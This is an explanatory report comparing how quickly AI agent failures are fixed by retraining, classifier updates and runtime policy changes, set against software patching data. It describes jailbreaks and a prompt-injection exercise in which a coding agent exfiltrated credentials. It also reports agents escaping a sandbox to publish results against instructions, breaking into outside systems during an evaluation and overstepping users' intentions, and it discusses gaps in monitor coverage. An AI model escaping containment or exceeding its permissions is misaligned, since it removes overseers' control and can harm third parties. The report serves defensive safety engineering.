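# How Quickly AI Agent Failures Are Fixed: Retraining, Classifier Updates and Runtime Policy Changes Compared

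## Where a fix can be made and how its delay is measured

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run code, read web pages, send messages and edit files, often taking many steps before a person looks at the result. Agents fail in ways their developers did not plan for. Some users persuade them to ignore their safeguards, some web pages contain instructions that hijack them, and some agents take harmful actions that nobody requested. When a failure is found in an agent already in use, the developer can retrain the model, update a smaller system that screens its traffic, or change the agent's instructions and permissions. These fixes differ in how quickly they can be made, how well they hold up and what else they break. Comparing them requires specifying where each change is made and which events mark the start and end of the delay.

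### The layers of a deployed agent

The innermost layer is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any input. Developers train refusals and other habits into them. Classifiers sit outside the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that check for potentially harmful requests or outputs during an interaction and block the response. Many classifiers read text, while others read the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, a suspicious pattern in the activations pauses the output while a separate check runs.

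The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's input. Tool permissions and the sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) determine which files, websites and commands the agent can use. An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox, whatever the model outputs. The outermost layer is account enforcement, which covers bans, identity checks and tighter rules for customers who look risky.

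Developers stack these layers because each one lets some attacks through, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If two layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. For example, if a model complies with 60% of attacks and the classifier in front of it misses one attack in six, 10% get through. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that the failures of detection systems may be correlated with those of the models they monitor. Because each layer can lower the jailbreak success rate, that rate is hard to interpret without knowing which layers were active. The jailbreak tests in the Astra card attack the main model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes that they measure only one layer.

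Not every organisation can change every layer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers who serve agents to users, tool providers, outside hosts and users. A company that rents a model can edit its own system prompt or revoke a tool at any time, but it usually has to wait for the developer to provide new weights.

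### Model-level and runtime-level fixes

A model-level fix changes the main model's weights, by further training or by replacing the model. A runtime-level fix changes something around the main model. It is a classifier update if it retrains or retunes a separate screening system, and a policy change if it needs no training, such as editing the system prompt, removing a permission or blocking an account.

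A classifier update counts as a runtime change because it leaves the main model as it was, even though the classifier itself has to be trained. The same weights still answer any request the classifier lets through, so the developer can concentrate on testing the classifier's errors and need not recheck every skill the agent has. The developer can also roll back to the earlier classifier without touching the model. In keeping with this division, OpenAI trained Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from the classifiers, so that the two would be less likely to fail together. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a study of a screening model that keeps learning from new jailbreaks after release, likewise presents its method as runtime safety.

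Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the defences differently. It groups system prompts, classifiers and training as defences of "the model", because they only change how likely bad behaviour is, and contrasts them with the environment, where a sandbox or a network rule sets a hard limit. That division is useful for judging how firm a barrier is, but how long a change takes depends more on whether anyone has to retrain the main model.

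Some mechanisms fit more than one category. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal setting, and applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. Building the setting required model-level work, but turning it on for another account is a policy change. An activation classifier is a separate system, but it reads the internals of one particular model, so retraining that model will probably require refitting the classifier.

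### Four kinds of failure

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In NIST's scheme, the attacker is the system's primary user. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, measures this breadth by counting how many of eight target questions an attack gets the guarded system to answer in detail comparable to an undefended model's. No attack succeeded on all eight in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers).

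A misuse pattern is harmful use that recurs across requests or accounts, with or without a jailbreak. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps, spread over sessions, accounts and tools, into a harmful workflow. A classifier that sees one exchange at a time has little evidence of such a workflow. Monitoring over longer periods and acting against the account are more likely to work.

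In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or tool output that the agent reads, and these instructions divert the agent from its user's task, often at the user's expense. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "direct" for cases in which the primary user types the instructions. Cases can fall between the two. In a February 2026 Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a malicious prompt, and the agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from a legitimate user, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack. Retraining was therefore not a serious option for fixing this failure, however quickly it could be done.

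An unprompted failure has no attacker, so there is no hostile prompt to screen for. The developer has to change how the agent tends to act or monitor and limit its actions. OpenAI did both after an internal model got around its sandbox and published its results on a public site, though it had been told to post them only to a company chat channel (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

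### Starting and stopping the clock

Patch latency is the time between two stated events, usually from the report of a failure to when a fix is in use. At least seven events can serve as the start or end point.

The first occurrence is when the failure first happens in the deployed system, and its date is often unknown. Detection is when someone notices the failure, and the report is when the developer hears about it. During triage, the developer decides how serious the failure is. In a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores a technique on what it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Assessors may raise the resulting level if no near-term mitigation exists, so a longer expected wait for a fix can make a case more urgent.

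A stopgap is a quick mitigation that reduces harm while the developer prepares a more lasting fix. The bluntest stopgap is to pause access altogether, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. A verified fix is one that someone has retested against the original failure and close variants of it. This retesting is difficult with agents. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which its model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on, but cautioned that the model would not always attempt the same action again because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. A rerun in which the failure does not recur is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for an ordinary program, and several reruns are better than one.

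Full rollout means the fix covers every place where the agent runs. Coverage can be incomplete even when the developer controls the servers. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra does not run on one of the company's APIs, and on some requests through another it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, full rollout, the last stage, may now be the critical one for ordinary software, because published fixes have been turned into working attacks within hours in demonstrations.

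In a hypothetical case, a jailbreak first works on day −20. A researcher notices it on day −6 and reports it on day 0. The developer triages the report the same day, puts a stopgap in place on day 1, verifies a retrained model on day 33 and serves it to all users on day 40.

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Patch latency |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Stopgap in use | 1 day |
| Report | Verified fix | 33 days |
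| Report | Full rollout | 40 days |
| Detection | Full rollout | 46 days |
| First occurrence | Full rollout | 60 days |

Every row is accurate, but a company that wants to look quick will quote the top one, so published intervals need to be read with this in mind. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the company fixed two vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent product within one business day. That interval starts when CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, reported a working attack. CAISI had found the flaws earlier but at first thought they couldn't be exploited, and the post doesn't say when it found them or when it changed its mind. Even when every event is dated, the length of the delay depends on the starting point. Anthropic's Fable 5 model returned to users 19 days after the US government order that led to its withdrawal, and 22 days after its release.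 The starting point also matters for promises about future fixes. Anthropic undertakes to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", which excludes the time spent on triage.

The unit of measurement can also mislead. *AIR* (2026), a study of automatic incident response inside agents, times the check that decides whether an incident has occurred, the containment and recovery, and the writing of a new rule to prevent a repeat. These delays occur within the agent's own working loop, and *AIR* warns against comparing them with breach-level security measures, which often span days to months. *AdaptiveGuard* reports a median of two update steps to full defence. This indicates how quickly it learns, but converting it into days requires knowing how long a team takes to collect examples, train, test and ship.

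### Failures that nobody has fixed yet

Some failures have no end date because they are still unfixed. Statisticians call these cases censored. If a report has been open for 60 days, its latency is known only to exceed 60 days. Leaving these cases out makes developers look faster than they are, because the hard problems tend to stay open longest.

Suppose a developer receives ten reports on the same day and fixes six of them, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 days. The other four are still open on day 60. The median of the six completed fixes is 6.5 days. The median of all ten lies between the fifth and sixth fix, at 17 days, and the mean cannot be calculated yet. When reports arrive at different times, the standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It starts with 100% of cases open and, on each day with a fix, multiplies the open share by (1 − d/n), where d is the number of fixes that day and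 n is the number of cases still open and under observation just before. An unfixed case counts in n until its observation ends, then drops out without counting as fixed.

Censoring is common in security data. *SoK* cites a Verizon finding that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. An average repair time calculated from that 26% would leave out the other 74% of vulnerabilities.

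### From delay to exposure

Latency alone is a poor measure of harm. A failure that one person triggers each month can wait; one that circulates on a public forum can't. A better measure is exposure, the expected number of successful attacks while the failure remains open:

E = Σ aₜ × pₜ

Here aₜ is the number of attempts on day t, and pₜ is the share of them that succeed against the whole stack. The sum covers every day in the chosen interval. If some successes are more serious than others, each one also needs a weight.

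In the invented case, suppose attackers make 100 attempts a day and 60% succeed. If the developer waits 40 days for the retrained model and does nothing else, exposure is 40 × 100 × 0.6 = 2,400 successful attacks. If a stopgap after one day cuts the success rate to 10%, there are 60 successes on the first day and 10 on each of the other 39, for a total of 450. Each extra day spent preparing the stopgap would add 50. These totals count only from the day of the report. If the attacks ran at the same rate for the 20 days before it, another 1,200 succeeded, and only faster detection could have prevented those.

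The stopgap also produces false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts. If the agent handles a million harmless requests a day and the stopgap wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it blocks 5,000 a day, or 195,000 over the 39 days. It prevents 1,950 successful attacks in that time, so it blocks 100 harmless requests for each successful attack it prevents. That is worthwhile if the attack would help someone disable a power grid, but not if it would only produce rude poems. A fallback, which sends flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, reduces the disruption to users but doesn't eliminate it.

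The invented error rates are fairly close to real ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier which approves commands in its coding agent misses about 17% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of benign commands. A 17% miss rate applied to attacks that succeed 60% of the time would leave a success rate of about 10%, as assumed above. But those figures describe an agent overstepping its instructions, whereas attackers adapt, so pₜ rarely stays where the stopgap put it. If attackers find a variant ten days after the stopgap goes in, and their success rate climbs back to 60%, the total over the 40 days is 60 + 100 + 1,740 = 1,900 successes. The stopgap has then prevented 500 successes instead of 1,950. If it keeps blocking harmless requests at the same rate, it has blocked 390 of them for each success it prevented.

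## What retraining, classifier updates and policy changes each require

In the invented case, the retrained model reached users after 40 days and the stopgap after one. Computing time probably accounts for little of such a gap. Most of the wait is spent finding the cause and checking that the change hasn't damaged anything else. The more of the agent's behaviour a change could affect, the more checking it needs. Removing a permission, for instance, affects only the tasks that used it.

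Some of this work can overlap, but a fix takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose a team needs three days to write training data, two days to write tests, one day to train and four days to run the tests. It can write the data and tests at the same time, so the fix takes eight days instead of ten. Doubling the speed of training would save only half a day.

### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

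OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a stack that allows all three kinds of fix. The card covers the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

| Part of the stack | What it acts on | Models | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Every reply | Sol, Terra, Luna | Further training of each model |
| Activation classifiers | The model's internal activity | Sol, Terra | Separate training and tuning for each model |
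| Older topical classifiers | Messages | Sol, Terra, Luna | Training a classifier that all three can share |
| Safety reasoner | Messages flagged by a classifier | Sol, Terra, Luna | Further training, or perhaps an edit to its written policy |
| Confirmation policy | Risky actions during computer use | Sol, Terra, Luna | An edit to the system message |
| Account rules | One user or customer | Sol, Terra, Luna | A new setting |

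Screening has two tiers. In the first, fast topical classifiers decide only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the message, it goes to the safety reasoner, a language model that matches the reply against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The system's catch rate for harmful messages is the first tier's catch rate multiplied by the reasoner's catch rate on the messages it receives, so improving the reasoner doesn't help with messages the first tier missed. On a deliberately hard test set, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. To fix a miss, OpenAI first has to find out which tier let it through.

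Each activation classifier is fitted to one model, so if an attack evades the classifiers on both Sol and Terra, OpenAI has to retrain both. OpenAI also can't finish a new model's activation classifier until the model's weights are nearly final, so a delay in this runtime work would delay the model's release.

### Retraining the model

Retraining starts with a diagnosis. An agent might delete the wrong files because its training data lacked such cases, because a reward favoured finishing the task regardless of harm, or because the system prompt pushed it too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, overstepped its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI had both models continue the same conversation openings to rule out a difference in what users had asked for. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, and it has seen stronger effects when the system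 prompt also calls for persistence. If so, the cause lies in both the weights and the prompt, and retraining alone would fix only part of the problem. Odd habits, such as the unprompted mentions of goblins that OpenAI had to trace in its models, can be even harder to explain.

The team then needs new data or a changed reward. For refusals on biological misuse, OpenAI combined synthetic examples, examples from real traffic and mixtures of the two, and added more wherever earlier models had refused too little or too much. The data has to address both errors, because a model trained only on harmful requests can learn to refuse the whole subject. A failure that develops over a long task takes more work to fix, because the developer has to build an environment in which the agent could misbehave, score what it does there, and make sure that it can't get out.

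That last requirement can delay everything else. After agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), one large reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, which delayed any fix that depended on it.

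Developers rarely publish how long a corrective training run takes. For small models, it can take only hours. One of OpenAI's benchmarks gives an AI agent five hours and a single graphics processor to improve open models of up to four billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, but a narrow correction needs much less computation than the original training, so even for them the run may not be the longest step.

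Retraining probably requires broad evaluation, because new weights can change any of a model's behavior. The GPT-5.6 card covers health advice, factual errors, prompt injection and how readable the model's reasoning is, along with the refusals that OpenAI set out to improve. Testing only for excessive refusals would have missed a decline in safety on biology requests. Sol handled 98.9% of harmless biology requests without refusing too much, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe replies to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

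Before releasing a model, OpenAI also simulates its deployment by having it regenerate the last reply in past conversations and counting the violations. For ordinary chat, the simulated rates are typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change files, and those files have changed since the original conversation, so OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge comparing simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulation for the real run 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but building such a simulator takes considerable work.

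Testing and repair can overlap. Four private red-teaming organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and OpenAI fixed problems as they reported them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that a limited preview for trusted partners began on 26 June at the US government's request. General release followed on 9 July, 36 days after the testers first got access and 13 days after the preview began. GPT-5.6 was a new flagship under government scrutiny, so a narrow correction to an existing model could go faster. OpenAI responded to the testers' reports by improving the policies and the safeguards around the model, so even before launch it dealt with newly found jailbreaks mainly at runtime.

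OpenAI did retrain for its next flagship, Astra. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But on 1 September, 54 days after Sol's general release, Astra was still unreleased. The stronger refusals had to wait for the rest of the new model, so the delay reflects the schedule for the whole model.

Smaller revisions come out more often. OpenAI added its first safety results for the small model GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists two further updates to Luna in October, the second dated the 29th. If a developer releases a revision every 20 days or so, a correction that is ready at a random time waits ten days on average for the next one. The wait may be much shorter if the developer ships the correction alone, but the developer then has to run a full evaluation for a single fix.

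### Updating a classifier

A classifier needs a written boundary between what it should block and what it should allow. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited uses such as building ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It blocks the two most dangerous categories and, as an adjustable safety margin, part of the third. Anthropic also aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so that part of the boundary should move whenever those models improve, even if nobody has attacked the classifier.

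Developers next turn the boundary and the reported attack into training data. In the method that *Constitutional Classifiers++* builds on, a language model writes many prompts and replies on each side of the boundary, and the developers then translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A classifier trained only on the reported attack might learn its wording and miss a paraphrase. The benchmark RapidResponseBench also tests the idea of generating variations on a reported jailbreak.

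The most detailed published timings come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns classifiers against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Creating a new classifier from a reported attack took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could add days. Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, training on variations of the earlier half and testing on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Even the later prompts were written to beat a previous classifier, so the result measures how well the update covers an ongoing campaign, not how well it holds up once attackers target the update itself.

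The classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless requests, only about one flag in 54 is a real attack. Moving the threshold is the fastest classifier update because it requires no training, but it can't make the classifier recognise an attack that scores lower than ordinary traffic.

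Choosing a threshold well requires accurately labelled harmless examples. If the target is a false positive rate of 0.1% and 0.2% of the examples labelled harmless are really attacks, the team can't tell whether it has met the target. People have to check the doubtful cases, which is slow.

A trial on live traffic comes next, often in shadow mode, where the new classifier scores real requests while the old one still controls what gets blocked. By a standard rule, if a classifier makes no errors on n harmless requests, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes at least 30,000 harmless requests without a false positive. A popular service gets that many in minutes, but its operators may still run the trial for a week because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic. A specialised agent with 500 requests a day would need two months.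 Shadow mode also can't show how attackers will adapt to the new classifier, because it isn't blocking them yet.

The whole process therefore takes much longer than the training alone. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but attacks that expose a basic weakness may need a new kind of defence and take weeks to months to fix. It spent several weeks rewriting Fable 5's biology classifier, and most of the steps involved human judgement about the boundary.

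Anthropic also expected a highly effective public universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. This forecast depends on how often people find such jailbreaks and how quickly Anthropic can respond. If each one keeps working for five days, the forecast holds only when new ones appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days. If people found one every week, the same five-day response would leave the system vulnerable most of the time.

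### A release process built for quick updates

Cisco, the networking company, sells a service that screens other companies' language models, so a bad update can disrupt many businesses at once. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco tries to update the service quickly without disrupting them.

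The process begins before any customer reports an attack. Every night, software collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability listings, and scores each attack it finds:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the technique, M the priority of the models it affects, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of carrying out the attack. Scores run from 0 to 5, and attacks above a threshold go to a human analyst. A high-priority technique (T = 5) that affects an important model (M = 4) and is easy to use (E = 4), but is known only from a low-credibility source (S = 2), scores 3.7. With a fully credible source it would score 4.7. The formula thus gives higher scores to attacks that people are already using than to those in new academic papers, which saves effort but can delay the response to a new attack.

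A fix can then take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route is a signature, a hand-written rule that looks for particular text patterns. It requires no training, so it counts as a policy change even though it is part of the screening system. The team runs the new rule over every prompt it has stored and inspects any difference in what the system flags. It then tests the rule with the full screening system in a staging environment and releases it gradually to customers. Signatures work well against attacks that reuse a template but are much less effective against attacks that can be reworded.

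Releasing a new detection model is the slow route and takes "several days to weeks". The team first runs the model beside the current version in a test environment, on a selected set of prompts, and studies where the two disagree. If the new model makes a systematic mistake, the team can often patch it with a signature instead of retraining. The model then runs in shadow mode on production traffic, and customers move over to it a few at a time.

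Both routes depend on never altering a released version. Each update becomes a new version that runs alongside the old ones, and a central program decides which version each customer uses. To roll back, the team sends customers to the previous version, which is still running. Freezing the parts also speeds up testing, because the system can reuse the detection models' stored scores when only the signatures have changed.

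Swanda and colleagues are describing their own employer's product, and they give no measured times for the fast route, only the aim of releasing signatures quickly. The design is still informative because it separates predictable changes from unpredictable ones. A text rule affects only the prompts that match it, which the team can count in advance, while retraining a model can change how it handles any prompt.

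### Changing a policy

A policy change has the fewest steps because someone only has to edit the policy, run a short test and deploy it. For example, GPT-5.6's confirmation policy determines which risky actions the agent must ask the user about first when it operates a computer. OpenAI trained the model to follow whatever confirmation policy it receives, and puts the current one in the system message. One stated benefit is the "ability to rapidly update the system-level policy if issues are identified". If the agent makes some kind of purchase without asking, OpenAI can add a line to the policy. This is fast because OpenAI has already trained the model to follow the policy, but the new line will work only as reliably as the model obeys it.

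Prompts can also supply facts that the weights lack, so a developer does not need to retrain a model to correct a single fact. In August 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) posted a passage from Claude's system prompt saying that the US government had restricted Anthropic's models in June and lifted the restrictions later that month. These events took place after Claude's training data ended, so without the passage Claude might have denied that they happened.

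A written policy can also control a classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that reads a policy along with the content and decides whether the content breaks it, so changing the policy requires no training. The safety reasoner in the GPT-5.6 stack is similar and may also allow policy changes without training. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could still be more accurate.

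How much testing a policy change needs depends on whether ordinary software or the model enforces it. If an administrator revokes the agent's permission to send email, software blocks every attempt, so testers only need to find out which legitimate tasks stop working. The effect of a new sentence in the system prompt is less predictable, because the model may ignore it in a long task or apply it where nobody intended. Account rules are easy to limit to one suspect. For example, companies that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole company. A determined attacker may still open another account.

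Developers sometimes train a policy into the model once they have time. For a long time before GPT-5.6, OpenAI used extra prompting to keep its agents from overwriting users' files. For GPT-5.6, it trained the behaviour instead, so that the agent could work more independently without such cautious instructions. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, but the two scored the same on a measure that also required finishing the task.

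### Getting the fix to users

A finished fix still has to reach the place where the agent runs. With a hosted service, the model and everything around it run on the developer's own servers, so a single change can apply to every user's next request. In practice, developers often update one product at a time. When OpenAI deployed new versions of Sol and Luna on 6 August, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's own services, with access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Business customers may also stay on a fixed version of a model so that their product doesn't change without warning, but they keep that version's flaws until they switch.

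An on-device model runs on the user's phone or laptop, so new weights have to arrive through an app or system update. The update may be several gigabytes, and the device has to be online and accept it. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time on the old version and 10% on the new one. If 70% of devices have updated after a week, and attacks are spread evenly across all devices, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. Changes to classifiers and prompts stored on the device have to arrive through the same kind of update. The developer can act faster on anything the agent needs from a server, for example by refusing connections from old versions.

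This average holds only if device owners want the fix. Victims of prompt injection do, because the attack works against them, but someone jailbreaking the model has good reason to decline the update. An on-device fix may therefore protect nearly all potential injection victims while barely slowing deliberate misusers.

Developers can't recall weights that people have downloaded. They can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it, run it without classifiers, or train its refusals away, so a fix never reaches full rollout. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report covers a related danger, that a thief could run its model privately without safeguards or spread a version stripped of them. Anthropic relies on preventing the theft and on shutting down copies that become widely available. A developer that releases its weights openly gives up the first defence and most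 of the second. Companies that host an open model can still use all three kinds of fix for their own customers.

### When runtime fixes are slower

Runtime fixes are usually faster than model-level fixes. The most obvious exception is returning to the previous weights, a model-level fix that takes no training and little new testing if the previous version is still running on the developer's servers. This can be faster than building a classifier for a failure that appeared only in the new version. However, users lose whatever the new version did better, and any weaknesses fixed in the new version come back.

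Runtime work can also be slow. A classifier can't help until someone defines what it should block, which took Anthropic weeks for biology. Containment may require engineering as well as a changed setting, as when OpenAI paused for two weeks to strengthen its training environment. A developer already running final tests on a corrected model could release it before a new classifier or stronger containment was ready.

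The speed of a fix also depends on how many people have to act. If 1,000 companies use the same hosted model, each with its own system prompt, fixing a failure by editing those prompts takes 1,000 separate decisions. The model's developer can retrain once and reach every company that hasn't locked itself to a particular version. A central classifier would be faster still, but some failures give it nothing to detect. If an agent misreports its own work, for instance, the message may look normal.

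The comparison also changes if it measures time to a verified fix. Suppose each attempt takes t days and has a chance q of passing a retest with close variants of the attack. If the attempts are independent, the expected time to a verified fix is t/q. Retraining that takes 20 days per attempt and passes 80% of the time has an expected time of 25 days. A three-day classifier update that passes only 25% of the time is still faster, at 12 days, and becomes slower only if its chance of passing drops below 12%. However, assuming independence underestimates the classifier's expected time. If the first update failed because the classifier can't detect something that the attack exploits, training it again on more examples will probably fail for the same reason.

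## What software patching records show about quick and lasting fixes

Software companies have long had a similar choice between repairing faulty code and putting a filter in front of it while they work on the repair. Their records are much larger and better dated than anything AI developers have published, so they give some idea of how long repairs take, how often they fail and what goes wrong when a team hurries. The records are an imperfect guide to AI agents because developers can't correct a model line by line, as they can with code.

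### How long patches take

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the official list. The median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Organisations fully remediated 26% of them, down from 38%.

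The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, and its own summary gives a much lower median than 43 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the median time from detection to closure at nine days. The most likely explanation is that Abbasi counts each flaw on each machine separately, while the 43 days run until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. If an organisation has 20 vulnerable machines, each with the same constant daily chance of getting the patch and a median wait of nine days, the median wait for the last machine is 44 days.

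Abbasi also reports how many instances remain open, which avoids the problem of counting only completed fixes. About 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and 9% had no prospect of closing soon. Organisations closed more instances than in any previous year, but the total number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys sells remediation software, so its conclusion that only automation can close the gap deserves some caution. Still, an AI developer could also fall behind if jailbreak reports multiplied, even if its engineers fixed each one as fast as before.

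Both medians mostly measure how quickly customers install patches that already exist. An AI developer is more like the vendor who has to write the patch. Google Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix what it reports. If users can get a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details (Google Project Zero, 2019). Schoen (2022) found that vendors fixed 93.4% of the 376 issues the team reported between 2019 and 2021.

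More recent fixes seem to come faster. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 completed fixes for flaws reported that year. The median time from report to fix was 42 days, and only three fixes took more than 90 days. Its equivalent list for flaws reported from June 2025 onwards, *Reporting Transparency 2025*, has 37 fixes with a median of 75 days, and 13 of them took more than 90 days.

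Most of this improvement probably comes from leaving out open reports. The 42-day median excludes another 50 of the 2026 reports that were still open, six of them past their deadline. Including them with the Kaplan–Meier estimator gives a median of about 71 days across all 107 reports, close to the earlier figure. This comparison is still rough because the mix of vendors and products changed between the two lists.

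A vendor can also finish a fix weeks before anyone receives it. Samsung fixed one of the 2025 flaws 36 days after the report, but the first phone known to have the fix got it on day 57. For most of the flaws, Project Zero lists the date a fix first protected users as unknown.

### Deadlines that depend on exposure

CISA's figures are deadlines, so they reflect how fast a government thinks organisations should act, which may be faster than they can. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is a compulsory order to US civilian agencies. It replaces a single deadline for known exploited flaws with several, based on whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it gives them total or partial control, and whether the vulnerable system is reachable from a public network. The combinations below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline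 SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to applying the order.

| Known exploited? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if publicly exposed | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
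| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

CyberScoop reported that agencies have 180 days to start meeting these deadlines, which gives them until 7 December 2026. It is too early to know how many will succeed, but a three-day deadline looks ambitious compared with a 43-day median.

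In six of the eight rows, taking a system off the public network gives the agency more time. For an automatable flaw that allows total control but that nobody is known to have exploited, the deadline moves from three days to 60. CISA in effect lets agencies use a quick policy change to gain time for a slower repair. A company could do the same with an AI agent by cutting off its access to untrusted web pages while the developer trains it to resist prompt injection.

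### Filters in front of unrepaired code

Often an organisation can't limit who can reach a system. A shop's website, for example, has to be open to strangers. The organisation may then use virtual patching, in which a filter recognises and blocks an attack before it reaches the faulty code. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, does this with a web application firewall that inspects incoming requests. When someone published a flaw in WHMCS, a program used by web hosting companies, Cloudflare added firewall rules against it the same day. In December 2025 it added rules against a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. TechInformed reported that this flaw had the highest possible severity score. The rules gave Cloudflare's customers some protection before they had repaired their own software.

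A classifier in front of an unchanged model works much like a firewall, and both have trouble with anything they can't inspect in full. Cloudflare's firewall could hold 128 kilobytes of each request for inspection, and the company started raising this limit to one megabyte to protect more of the sites that used React. Similarly, a classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss a problem that only shows across several.

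Blocking a jailbreak is usually harder, though. An attack on faulty code has to trigger a specific fault, which limits the form the request can take, while the author of a jailbreak can rephrase it, translate it or tell it as a story. A good firewall rule may hold until the programmers finish the patch, but a classifier may need updating before the developer has retrained the model. Software teams can also expect to retire a virtual patch once the code is fixed, whereas an AI developer may have to keep the classifier indefinitely because retraining may reduce a weakness without removing it.

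### How often patches fail

Repairing the code doesn't always fix the flaw either. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested patches for packages used with Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. They collected working exploits for four serious types of flaw and ran them against the patched versions. Of 947 patches, 812 blocked the exploit and 94 didn't. The other 41 wouldn't install or were no longer available. Excluding those, about 10% of the patches failed.

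The true failure rate could be lower, because the researchers may sometimes have tested the wrong change. When an advisory didn't name a patched version, they searched the project's history for a likely one. The rate could also be higher, because each success shows only that the patch stopped one exploit. A close variant might still get through, so some of the 812 probably wouldn't qualify as verified fixes.

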